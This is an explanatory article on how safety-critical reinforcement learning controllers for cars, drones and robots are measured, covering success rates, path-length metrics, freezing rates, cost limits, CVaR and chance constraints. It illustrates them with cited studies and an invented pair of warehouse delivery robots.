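# Metrics for safety-critical reinforcement learning controllers and the definition of a safety score

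## A learned controller and the five things measured about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a neural network. Researchers have trained such networks to steer cars, drones and robot arms, to set drug doses and to balance power grids. These applications are safety-critical because a wrong action can injure people or destroy equipment. El Mabsout (2025), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, gives the examples of air traffic control and an oven that must not burn the house down.

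Before anyone puts a learned controller to such a use, someone has to judge it, usually by a few measurements: how often it finishes the task, how often it breaks a safety rule, how well its decisions match correct ones, how often it makes errors, and how quickly it reacts. Developers often combine several of these into one number called a safety score, a term that no standard defines. Two papers can both report a safety of 95% while counting different things, and a score can rise even if the controller hurts as many people as before.

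*Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) notes that industry has not widely adopted the technology and that studies of it use incompatible metrics. The paper compares four learned controllers with a classical one, which engineers derive from equations describing the machine. The classical controller was competitive on accuracy, simplicity and reliability in several tests. But when the tests combined motor limits with behaviour that the equations left out, it became unstable and the learned controllers did not. This gives engineers a reason to want learned controllers, which makes measuring them more important in safety-critical uses.

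### How the controller learns

In *Benchmarking Lane-changing Decision-making for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and Zhao (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a program to decide when a simulated car on a three-lane highway should change lanes. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which the program receives as a small overhead picture of the traffic from 25 metres behind the car to 50 metres ahead. (Real sensors usually capture only part of the state, which engineers call an *observation*.) The *action* is one of three commands: stay in lane, go left or go right. After each action, the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designers assign to what happened. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to success, failure or time-out.

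The *policy*, which control engineers call a controller, is the function that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it more generally, as a probability distribution over the possible actions at every state. The same controller may therefore act differently in the same state, which is one reason testers run many episodes.

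In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network or follows directly from the outputs of one. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) used a small network to drive a wheeled robot around obstacles. Its 21 inputs are 19 distance readings from a scanner and the direction and distance of the target. They feed into two layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum on if it is positive. The network has three outputs, for turning left, going straight and turning right, and the robot takes the action with the highest value. A plain network of this shape has 5,763 adjustable numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "keep away from walls". An inspector can therefore learn very little from reading the network, and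 most of what anyone knows about its safety comes from tests.

Training sets those numbers. The sum of the rewards in an episode is its *return*:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward after the first action and r_T the reward after the last. The aim is the policy with the highest expected return, that is, the highest average over the episodes it would produce. (Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor a little below 1 for every step of delay, so that early rewards weigh more.) Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe many of the algorithms as a loop of two steps: estimate from experience how good the current policy is, then use the estimate to pick a better one. The loop can run for a long time. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million time steps.

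### Why total reward is not a measure of safety

The designers included a penalty for collisions in the reward, but the return adds this penalty to the other reward terms. A controller can therefore crash more often and still earn a higher return if it gains enough on the other terms.

The highway car earns up to 0.2 points for each decision to stay in lane, in proportion to speed, with the full amount at 60 km/h. A lane change loses it 1 point, and it earns nothing for speed in that step. A collision also loses it 1 point, so five steps in lane at 60 km/h offset the penalty for one collision. In a single step, a crash can even score higher than the manoeuvre that avoids it. A car that stays in lane at 60 km/h and hits the vehicle in front scores 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 for that step, while a car that moves safely into the next lane scores −1.0. Over a whole episode the order may well reverse, because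 a car that crashes can lose the rewards it would have earned afterwards, and the trained controllers did avoid most collisions.

The test results of Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained controllers with three algorithms, D3QN, A2C and PPO, and all three ended training at a similar level of performance. In 422 fixed test scenarios, however, the PPO controller collided in 3, the D3QN controller in 40 and the A2C controller in 60. In the 25 scenarios where a stationary vehicle suddenly appears, A2C collided every time and PPO twice. Part of the gap must come from unfamiliarity, since the training traffic contained no vehicle slower than 20 km/h, but a training curve cannot reveal that weakness.

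Raising the penalty for a collision to 100 points, or 10,000, only changes the exchange rate, and somebody still has to decide which rate is right. Knox and colleagues test the rate by finding the crash risk at which a reward function assigns equal value to taking a risky course and declining it, then comparing that risk with what people would accept. This is one of eight sanity checks they developed and applied to reward functions from 19 papers on autonomous driving. Most of the reward functions failed the first three checks, including this one.

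They also checked what the sum includes, and found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded behaviour that the designers thought helpful, such as staying near the centre of the lane, as well as the outcomes they wanted. This can speed up learning, but it also means that a controller can get a high return for tidy driving, and that a penalty on lane changes counts against a car that moves over to give a pedestrian room. Many researchers therefore keep a separate number for unsafe steps, the *cost*, and set a limit on it.

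### Violation, hazard and harm

Once safety is taken out of the reward, there are three different things that could be counted to measure it. The drone of Senczyszyn and colleagues illustrates the differences. It delivers packages in a forest, and its operating requirements include a top speed of 15 m/s and a distance of at least 0.25 m from any obstacle.

Suppose the drone passes 0.20 m from a tree trunk. That is a *violation*, an event that breaks a stated safety requirement, whether or not anyone is hurt. The *hazard* is the state or behaviour that can lead to harm, here flying so close to the trunk that a gust could push the drone into it. *Harm* is actual injury, death or damage, such as a smashed rotor or a cut on the head of someone standing below.

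Violations without harm are common. In the basic test, the drone flew past a single tree 20 times in still air. It got round the tree every time, a success rate of 100%, but it also came closer than the required distance, without harm. In a 9 m/s wind, the success rate fell to 55%, which the researchers attributed mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. Their analysis counts a failed mission as a loss, alongside injury and damage, so some of the failed flights may not have been crashes. The close passes in still air seem to have been an early sign of the failures in wind, though 20 flights per condition is a small sample.

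A hazard or a harm can also occur without a violation. A drone that passes the trunk at 0.30 m, at full speed in a gale, satisfies the rule but is still in danger. If no requirement covers dropped packages, a package that lands on someone's foot is a harm, but the log contains no violation. Senczyszyn and colleagues list the breach of minimum distance itself as a hazard, so in their analysis the violation and the hazard occur at the same moment. Distinguishing them is still useful because the 0.25 m is a designer's judgement about where danger begins, and it may be too small or too large.

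### Five measures and many safety scores

Developers commonly report five things about a learned controller: task completion, safety, decision accuracy, error rate and latency. Task completion measures whether the controller reaches its goal, normally before a time limit. The safety measure should show how often, for how long or how badly the controller did something dangerous or forbidden. Decision accuracy is how often or how closely the controller's actions match a reference that testers take as correct, such as an expert's choices. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them, so it depends on what the tester counts as an error and as an opportunity. Latency is the time from an observation to when the action based on it takes effect.

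A good result on one of these measures guarantees little about the others. In the simulated robot-arm tests in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision did not end the episode, so the arm could pass through a pillar and still reach its target. The success rate stayed near 100% even for a controller that collided in 80% of episodes. A controller can also be accurate but have high latency. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that when a pedestrian steps into the road, a correct decision may still be unsafe if it arrives too late.

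"Safety" can also mean different things. For example, if ten drones fly under the same controller in a single 100-second test flight and one of them scrapes along a wall for one second, how safe the flight was depends on the definition used.

- Wang and colleagues define their safety rate as the share of episodes without a collision. There was one episode and it had a collision, so the answer is 0%.
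- In *GCBF+* (2024), a work on controlling many robots at once, the safety rate is the share of agents that never collide. Nine of the ten drones did not, which makes 90%.
- Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, use the share of time that the system spends outside a set of dangerous states. For the drone that hit the wall this is 99%.

Qin and colleagues also use a relative safety rate, which compares the controller with one that heads for the goal and ignores safety. The rate is (α₁ − α₂) / (1 − α₂), where α₁ is the share of time the tested controller is safe and α₂ is the share for the goal-only controller. If a drone with the goal-only controller spent four seconds against the wall, the relative rate would be (0.99 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0.75. The same scrape can therefore be reported as a safety of 0%, 75%, 90% or 99%, depending on the metric.

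Each of these measures can be valid. The share of time spent safely makes sense where danger builds up over time, as with a ship that lingers in a busy channel. It is a poor guide where damage takes a fraction of a second, since a drone can be safe 99.9% of the time and kill someone in the remaining 0.1%. The share of safe agents suits a swarm, but for a single robot it is the same as the share of safe episodes.

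Some definitions don't involve flight. Corsi and colleagues specified properties that their wheeled robot should have, such as turning right when one obstacle is close on its left and another is in front. For each property, the *safe rate* is the percentage of the relevant input space (all combinations of sensor readings that match the described situation) in which the network obeys the property. They estimate it by dividing that space into ever smaller pieces and sampling the network's outputs in each. They note that this doesn't give the probability of a violation in use, because some combinations of readings occur far more often than others. The safe rate still revealed riskier behaviour late in training. It dropped after a long run of successful episodes, when the robot had begun to take shorter paths closer to the obstacles.

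Some safety scores are not proportions. Li and colleagues review robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, most of which learn by imitating demonstrations. One "Safety Score" used for such robots is a weighted sum of scores for perception, planning and execution. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines a safety score for perception alone, also a weighted sum, on a scale from 0 to 1. It warns that the score is not a percentage and is hard to interpret intuitively, so it provides verbal grades; 0.2 or less means "insufficient, high risk of fatality". *RefineDrive* (2026) uses a "continuous safety score" to train a driving system. The score rises with the margin by which the car clears obstacles and stays on the road, and with the time before the first violation, so a car that breaks a rule later scores higher, other things being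 equal. This is useful because training requires distinguishing bad attempts from worse ones, but it would be an odd way to tell a passenger how safe the car is.

### Two delivery robots

Such differences are easiest to see in one set of raw counts. The robots and test log below are invented. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy, and were chosen so that the measures disagree.

Two robots, A and B, carry parcels around a warehouse where people also work. Each completes 1,000 episodes, driving at up to 1.5 m/s. The safety requirement is that the robot touches nothing and nobody on its way, so every contact, however light, is a violation. No episode has more than one contact.

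| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered, no contact | 920 | 815 |
| Parcel delivered, with a contact | 40 | 5 |
| Delivery failed, with a contact | 20 | 5 |
| Time-out, no contact | 20 | 175 |
| **Total episodes** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Light brushes against a shelf | 58 | 4 |
| Strikes on a person | 2 | 6 |
| Duration of an episode | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Latency | median 50 ms, 99th percentile 400 ms | always 120 ms |

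Latencies are in milliseconds (thousandths of a second). Half of Robot A's actions take effect within 50 ms, the median, and about one in a hundred takes at least 400 ms, the 99th percentile. Robot B is typically slower, but its latency never varies.

Robot A delivers more parcels than Robot B but also has more collisions, nearly all of them with shelves. Robot B often runs out of time and rarely collides with anything, but it hits more people than Robot A does.

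## Task completion

Robot A delivered 960 of its 1,000 parcels and Robot B delivered 820. Their *success rates*, the share of episodes in which the controller finishes the task, are therefore 96.0% and 82.0%. These rates depend on what the tester counts as finishing, and a different definition can change which robot scores higher.

### What counts as a success

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that a robot navigating to a goal signal when it has finished. The robot should count as successful only if it is near the goal at that moment, by default within twice its body width. Without the signal, a robot that wandered past the goal by luck would count as successful. Testers should measure the distance along the shortest route the robot could take, because a robot can be one metre from its goal but on the wrong side of a wall.

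Tolerances for reaching the goal still vary. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical value for robots that follow directions in ordinary language. It also lists an *oracle success rate*, which counts a run as successful if the robot came close enough at any moment, even if it didn't stop, so a drone that flew over its landing pad and kept going would pass.

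The time limit matters at least as much. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) gives a robot 50 seconds to get through a crowd to its goal. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (Cao and Yun, 2022) gives a simulated car 13 seconds to get through a junction. In one run, the car waited at a roundabout even when it seemed safe to enter, and moved off only once the roundabout was empty, too late to finish. With a longer limit, the same driving might have counted as a success.

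A longer time limit could also reverse the ranking of the two delivery robots. Robot B timed out without a contact in 175 episodes and Robot A in 20. If a longer limit turned all of these into deliveries, B's success rate would rise to 99.5% and A's to 98.0%. Some of those episodes might never finish, so the actual gains could be smaller. The limit should depend on the task, for example on how long a customer or the traffic behind the robot can wait, and a success rate means little without a stated limit.

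### Partial completion and path length

A success rate gives no credit for getting most of the way. Driving researchers therefore often report *route completion*, the percentage of the route that the car covers. In the tests of *SimLingo* (2025), a learned driving system, a run ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route, stays blocked for more than 180 seconds or exceeds the time limit. (The benchmark multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions to get its driving score.)

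Partial credit is useful on long routes that few controllers finish, but an average doesn't show how completion varies between runs. A mean route completion of 90% could come from ten cars that each complete 90% of their route, for a success rate of 0%, or from nine cars that finish and one that never starts, for a success rate of 90%. The uncompleted part may also be the dangerous part, since the last tenth of a drone's flight includes the landing.

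Anderson and colleagues wanted a single main measure that also reflected efficiency, and proposed *success weighted by path length*, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. SPL is 0.5 both for a robot that succeeds in half its episodes, always by the shortest path, and for one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. These two robots are very different in terms of safety. Anderson and colleagues encouraged researchers to report other measures alongside SPL, including the number of contacts with obstacles.

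*Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) points out that pausing and turning on the spot do not lower SPL, because they add no length to the path. It also shows that the shortest path is often not the fastest, because tight turns around obstacles force a robot to slow down. The paper's alternative replaces the path lengths in SPL with times: S × T / max(C, T), where C is the time taken and T is the shortest time possible given how the robot can move.

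A metric that favors short paths can also penalize safer behavior. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, a robot arm trained with an extra reward term stayed 47.9 mm away from pillars instead of 9.6 mm, which made its path about 19% longer. If the path closer to the pillars were the shortest possible, a successful run along the longer path would score 1/1.19 = 0.84 instead of 1.

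SPL can also fail to reflect large differences in safety. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested controllers for a simulated delivery robot in city streets. Two of them each reached the destination in 87.5% of episodes, with SPLs of 0.865 and 0.870, but one averaged 5.28 collisions per episode and the other 1.59.

SPL at least counts failures as zeros. Many papers also report an average time or path length over successful runs only, which leaves out the worst runs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) paired a learned driving system with a simple safety monitor that can brake if the system misses an obstacle. They tested two versions of the monitor in ten runs each, with an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The average completion times were almost equal, at 15.30 and 15.14 seconds, but the car finished one run with the first version and seven with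 the second. The 15.30-second average is therefore the time of a single run and excludes the nine that ended in needless braking.

### Safe success rate

The *safe success rate* is the share of episodes that finish the task with no violation. Unlike the measures above, it changes if the robot hits something on the way and carries on. It can be far lower than the success rate. In tests by Xu and colleagues, almost no successful episode was also safe.

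Counting collisions as failures can also change the ranking. *PA-SaR* (2026) compares three conventional planners for search-and-rescue robots. These are not learned controllers, but the measures work the same way. The planner with no added safety margin finished most often, in 97.2% of runs. When collisions counted as failures, its rate fell to 50.2%, while the rate for a planner that adapts its safety margin was 81.2%. The planner with no added margin collided in 48.0% of its runs but still finished nearly all of those, so its completion rate barely reflected the collisions.

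*Successful but Unsafe* (2026) has a name for runs that count as successes despite a collision: "dirty" successes. Robot A has 40 of them among its 960 deliveries (4.2%) and Robot B has 5 among 820 (0.6%). Without them, the safe success rates are:

- Robot A: 920 / 1,000 = 92.0%
- Robot B: 815 / 1,000 = 81.5%

Robot A is still ahead by 10.5 points, a gap much too large to be chance over 1,000 episodes per robot. Under the current time limit, A is therefore more likely to deliver a parcel without touching anything.

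The safe success rate does not establish which robot is safer, because it counts a late parcel the same as a blow to a worker. Of A's 80 episodes without a safe success, 60 involved a contact and 20 were time-outs. Of B's 185, 10 involved a contact and 175 were time-outs. The rate also does not distinguish brushing against a shelf from striking a person, and B struck six people while A struck two.

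### The controller that does nothing

The *collision rate*, the share of episodes with at least one collision, does not measure task completion, so it is not enough on its own even when time-outs make the results hard to interpret. The rate is 6.0% for Robot A and 1.0% for Robot B, but a third robot that never left its charging dock would probably score 0%, better than both.

Trained controllers tend to leave tasks unfinished when caution carries little penalty. Qin and colleagues tested three controllers that had learned under a limit on unsafe steps, and found that they tended to brake when about to hit another vehicle and so often ran out of time. Scoring rules can also encourage this behaviour. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that under version 2.0 of a leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator, a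 car could score higher by stopping early to avoid further penalties.

Cao and Yun made the problem visible with a *freezing rate*, meant to capture cars that stand still or creep along:

freezing rate = 100% − success rate − collision rate

One study trained driving controllers with three standard algorithms and with its own variant of DQN, whose network includes an attention mechanism that gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most. Each controller then drove 10,000 test episodes at an intersection and 10,000 at a roundabout.

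| Junction | Controller | Collision rate | Success rate | Freezing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | DQN | 56.88% | 29.23% | 13.89% |
| Intersection | A2C | 65.51% | 34.49% | 0% |
| Intersection | PPO | 64.45% | 35.54% | 0% |
| Intersection | DQN with attention | 14.57% | 52.58% | 32.85% |
| Roundabout | DQN | 14.70% | 33.99% | 51.31% |
| Roundabout | A2C | 7.20% | 46.35% | 46.45% |
| Roundabout | PPO | 20.47% | 74.42% | 5.11% |
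| Roundabout | DQN with attention | 12.80% | 83.92% | 3.28% |

A2C has the lowest collision rate at the roundabout, but it froze in almost half of its episodes. In the episodes where it did not freeze, A2C collided 7.20 / (7.20 + 46.35) = 13.4% of the time, about the same as DQN with attention at 13.2%. Plain DQN collided in 14.70% of all its episodes, but in 30.2% of those where it did not freeze. This correction is rough because a car may freeze in exactly the situations where driving on would be most dangerous.

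At the intersection, adding attention to DQN cut the collision rate by 42 percentage points, but it raised the success rate by only 23 points and the freezing rate by 19. Some of that freezing was sensible, because other vehicles sometimes crashed and blocked the road. Cao and Yun observed that the car with attention then waited, while the car without it drove into the wreck. The freezing rate counts every episode that ends in neither success nor collision, so it doesn't distinguish an overly cautious car from one whose path is blocked.

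The formula also works only if no episode counts as both a success and a collision. Robot A sometimes hits a shelf and still delivers, so the formula gives it an impossible freezing rate of 100 − 96.0 − 6.0 = −2.0%. Replacing the success rate with the safe success rate gives 100 − 92.0 − 6.0 = 2.0%, which matches Robot A's 20 time-outs. The same correction gives 17.5% for Robot B.

### When stopping is safe and when it is a hazard

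Whether a high freezing rate is a problem depends on whether the machine has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without danger. A warehouse robot usually has one, since it can stop almost anywhere. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. A car can stop safely at the kerb but not in a live traffic lane, where, as Cao and Yun note, stopping can cause a chain of rear-end collisions.

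In drug dosing, doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. An insulin pump controller that never gives a dose will never cause an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. One remedy is to include missed doses in the safety requirements, for example by setting a maximum time between doses. A controller that does nothing then violates the requirements, and its failure shows up in the safety measure.

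In other cases, the designers want the car to stop. Bansal and colleagues also placed an obstacle in the car's lane and made the learned driving system fail to detect it. Without a monitor, the car hit the obstacle in every run. With either monitor, it braked to a stop every time, so its collision and completion rates were both 0%. A car that never started would get the same two numbers. The completion rate was 0% partly because the test ended as soon as the car stopped. In a separate simulator, where the planner could use the monitor's warning to change the route, the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

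Designers can also penalize freezing too heavily. In *TASC*, Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026) trained a service robot to cross a room full of walking people, with a 50-point penalty for either timing out or hitting a person. In 30,000 simulated test episodes, the robot timed out less than 0.5% of the time at every crowd size, but it hit a pedestrian in 4.5% of episodes with five people in the room and 17.4% with ten. Malmir and colleagues acknowledge that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people, but a reward that penalizes both failures equally does little to favor stopping.

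A controller that stands still can have many collisions. Xu and colleagues tested an imitation-trained controller that gave waiting a slightly higher probability than moving at crossings with signals. When it always took its most probable action, it sometimes waited forever. It reached its destination in 34.4% of episodes and averaged 7.19 collisions per episode. When it chose actions at random according to their probabilities, it arrived in 87.5% of episodes and averaged 5.28 collisions. The extra time among moving pedestrians may well explain the difference in collisions.

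### Counting safe goals during training

The measures so far usually describe a finished controller. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, apply a similar idea while the controller is still learning. Their simulated agent walks through one, two or three rooms to a goal, and each step inside a marked zone has a cost of 1. The *safe goal count* is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and keeps its costs within budget:

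safe goal count = Σ 1[goal reached in episode i, and Cⱼ(τᵢ) ≤ bⱼ for every j]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cⱼ(τᵢ) is the total cost of type j in episode i, and bⱼ is the budget for that type.

Girstl and colleagues prefer the safe goal count to average reward for several reasons. Researchers usually report average reward next to average cost, and no general rule determines how much extra cost a higher reward justifies. The safe goal count combines both in one easily interpreted number, and an agent that does nothing scores zero. The count can only rise, which makes it steadier than average reward. In their task the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, so a single episode in which it wanders until the 1,000-step limit scores −10 and cancels the reward for ten goals. The count also stays comparable when the layout changes, whereas a longer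 safe route lowers the reward even if the agent behaves just as well.

"Safe" is a weaker condition here than in the safe success rate, because the budget was 5, so an agent could take five steps in the forbidden zone and still score a safe goal. An episode with a cost of 6 and one with a cost of 600 both add nothing to the total. Girstl and colleagues count it as an advantage that extreme outliers do not distort the total, but this is a serious drawback for a safety-critical controller.

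The total also depends on how early the agent learned, so the paper adds a *safe goal rate*, the share of recent episodes that end in a safe goal. In the one-room task, the best methods finished above 80% and the paper's own method at about 70%. With three rooms, only the paper's method exceeded 30%, but the researchers had tuned it and left most of the other methods at default settings. Their agent took a random action a quarter of the time during training to explore, so these rates may understate how safely it would move without exploration.

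## Safety as a limit on cost and violations

The safe goal count treats an episode as safe if its costs stay within a budget. Researchers in *safe reinforcement learning*, which trains controllers to earn reward while limiting unsafe behaviour, usually define safety with this kind of budget. However, most apply it to the average cost per episode, so a controller can meet the budget and still have some episodes with very high costs.

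### Reward under a cost limit

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost for each step and a limit on the total. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, built a widely used set of simulated tasks on this framework. The aim is to

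maximise E[r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where r is the reward at each step, c the cost, d the limit and E the average over the episodes that the controller would produce. The sum of the costs in one episode is its *cost return*. (Many algorithms discount later costs during training, as they do later rewards, but test results usually give the plain sum.) A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

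Separating constraints from the reward can make a task easier to specify. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives the example of a heating system, where it is simpler to require a comfortable temperature and reward low energy use than to find one reward that balances both.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which works like a price on cost. The controller learns to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

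new λ = max(0, λ + α × (average cost return − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty weight rises while the average cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. Designers therefore don't have to set by hand how heavily collisions count against reward, but they must still choose and justify d.

The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty on cost, is adjusted in response to costs that have already occurred. It therefore lags behind the controller's behaviour, and the cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an update rule that damps these swings. To test such a rule, researchers need to measure how often, how far and for how long the cost exceeds the limit.

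### Measures of cost and violation

In this table, C is the cost return of an episode and d is the limit.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cost return | C = c₁ + … + c_T, the total cost of one episode |
| Normalised cost | average C / d, so 1 means exactly at the limit |
| Cost rate | total cost during training / total steps during training |
| Violation rate | episodes with at least one violation / all episodes |
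| Violation magnitude | average of max(C − d, 0), the excess over the limit |
| Time to recovery | number of training rounds from the first one over the limit to the next one within it |
| Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) | longest unbroken run of unsafe steps / episode length, taking the worst episode in each batch and averaging over batches |

For the two delivery robots, every contact is a violation, so their violation rates equal their collision rates, 6.0% for Robot A and 1.0% for Robot B. If each contact had a cost of 1, the average cost returns would be 0.06 and 0.01, because no episode has more than one contact. In general the two measures differ. A robot that bumped into shelves 50 times in one episode would add 50 to the total cost but only one episode to the violation count.

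"Violation" often has another meaning in this literature. Zhang and colleagues count how often the cost exceeds its limit, so an episode with 20 unsafe steps and a limit of 25 contains no violation. When they tested trained controllers on a simulated swimming robot, one had an average cost of 21.34 and a violation rate of 37.85%, while another had a higher average cost (22.44) but a lower violation rate (28.02%).

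A method can also reduce the violation rate much more than the violation magnitude, or the reverse. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box, Zhang and colleagues compared their update rule with an older one called PID. With the algorithm PPO, their rule reduced the violation rate during training from 62% to 42%, but the magnitude only from 12.4 to 11.7. With another algorithm, DDPG, the rate fell only from 52% to 47%, while the magnitude fell from 7.3 to 2.9. The PPO results varied a lot between training runs, so the exact sizes of those changes are uncertain.

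*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures time to recovery under the name "time to safety". Its algorithm makes gentler corrections when a small change to the controller has a large effect on its cost. With a simulated humanoid, recovery took an average of 6.17 training rounds in these sensitive cases and 2.33 in the least sensitive ones. These figures measure how long training keeps producing controllers that are over the limit, not how many seconds a robot takes to leave an unsafe state after entering it.

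Eckel and colleagues introduced EMCC because two controllers can have similar total costs while one makes brief mistakes and the other stays in danger. They illustrate this with two paths through a forbidden area, one with up to eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. They also tested it in a task where an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. Two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same cost rate of 0.11 in the hardest version. In the last third of training, however, the EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. (These values are averages over the worst tenth of batches.)

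A controller can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. In the same task, the algorithm TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, 0.19, because it had learned a short route straight through the forbidden area. Its final cost was 9 per episode, over the limit of 5. An episode lasts 50 steps, so nine unsafe steps in a row would produce an EMCC of 9/50, or 0.18, close to the observed value. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost return, which reveals this kind of failure.

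### Two controllers with the same average cost

Suppose that an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the limit on average cost per episode is 25. A steady controller with a cost of 25 in every episode meets the limit. So does an erratic controller with a cost of 0 in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth, because its average is also 1,000 / 40 = 25.

| | Steady controller | Erratic controller |
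|---|---|---|
| Average cost return | 25 | 25 |
| Normalised cost | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cost per step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 2.5% |
| Episodes over the limit | 0% | 2.5% |
| Violation magnitude | 0 | 24.4 |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 |

Which controller is more dangerous depends on what the cost represents. If it represents wear on a motor, or if every unsafe step carries the same small chance of an accident, the two are equally dangerous in the long run. But if danger builds up the longer a state lasts, as when a patient's blood sugar stays too low, the erratic controller is much worse. Both controllers have the same average cost in all of these cases, so it can't be used to choose between them.

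### Limiting the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share of outcomes. For a chosen share α, its usual formula is

CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C ≥ q]

where q is the cost that only a share α of episodes exceeds. For the erratic controller, the worst 5% of 40 episodes are two episodes, one with a cost of 1,000 and one with a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 500. (The formula needs care here because 39 episodes tie at zero. Taken literally, it would average all 40.) A limit of 25 on the CVaR would reject the erratic controller and accept the steady one.

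Eckel and colleagues report the CVaR for the worst half of test episodes. In a task where a robot drives to goals around hazards, the average cost was 42.6 for CPO and 57.1 for another algorithm, SAC-Lag. In the worst half of episodes, CPO's average cost was slightly higher, at 85.2 compared with 83.0 for SAC-Lag. That difference is too small to be meaningful with ten test episodes per controller, but CPO's large advantage in average cost had disappeared. CPO's CVaR is exactly twice its average over all episodes, so the better half of its episodes had no cost.

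To use CVaR, designers must decide which share of outcomes matters, and testers need enough episodes to observe that share. Controllers trained to limit CVaR may also become overly cautious. WCSAC, which trains controllers this way, kept its final cost close to zero in three of the four versions of the forbidden-circle task. But Eckel and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as very conservative, since they settled in safe positions that earned less reward.

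A *chance constraint* limits a probability instead of an average:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

The erratic controller passes with δ = 5%, because only 2.5% of its episodes exceed the limit, but fails with δ = 1%. The steady controller passes with either value. If the requirement is instead that at most 5% of episodes contain any unsafe step, the steady controller fails because all of its episodes contain one. Under the same 5% rule, Robot B would pass and Robot A would fail. A chance constraint doesn't measure how far an episode exceeds the limit, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 1,000.

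Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the allowed probability of any unsafe step to zero. They argue that a positive cost limit suits battery use or wear, for example, but makes no sense where any cost means a catastrophe. A limit of zero also removes the averaging problem, because costs cannot be negative and their average can be zero only if practically every episode has no cost.

Avoiding every violation is hard, though. Wagner and colleagues' controllers completed 99% of episodes without a violation in a task where a car drives in circles, but only 66% to 79% in four harder tasks. Some competing algorithms were safer in the harder tasks but had negative average rewards. The researchers also trained the competing algorithms with a limit of 15 instead of 0, which made the controllers significantly less safe in the easier tasks without substantially raising their rewards.

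Their results also show that average cost can be a poor indicator of the share of safe episodes. In the circle task, controllers trained with CPPO-PID had a higher average cost than those trained with TRPO-Lag (27 versus 18) but completed more episodes without a violation (91% versus 81%). Results for both methods varied widely between runs.

A *state-by-state constraint* requires the controller to be safe at every step. This involves looking ahead, because a car five metres from a wall at 100 km/h has not hit anything but can no longer avoid doing so. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, express this with a function h(s), which is positive if state s breaks the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. They then define

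V(s) = min over controllers of [max over future steps of h]

V(s) is the worst violation that will follow from state s under the best possible controller. A state is *feasible* if V(s) ≤ 0, meaning that some controller can stay safe from there on. The steady and erratic controllers would both fail a state-by-state constraint because they enter unsafe states.

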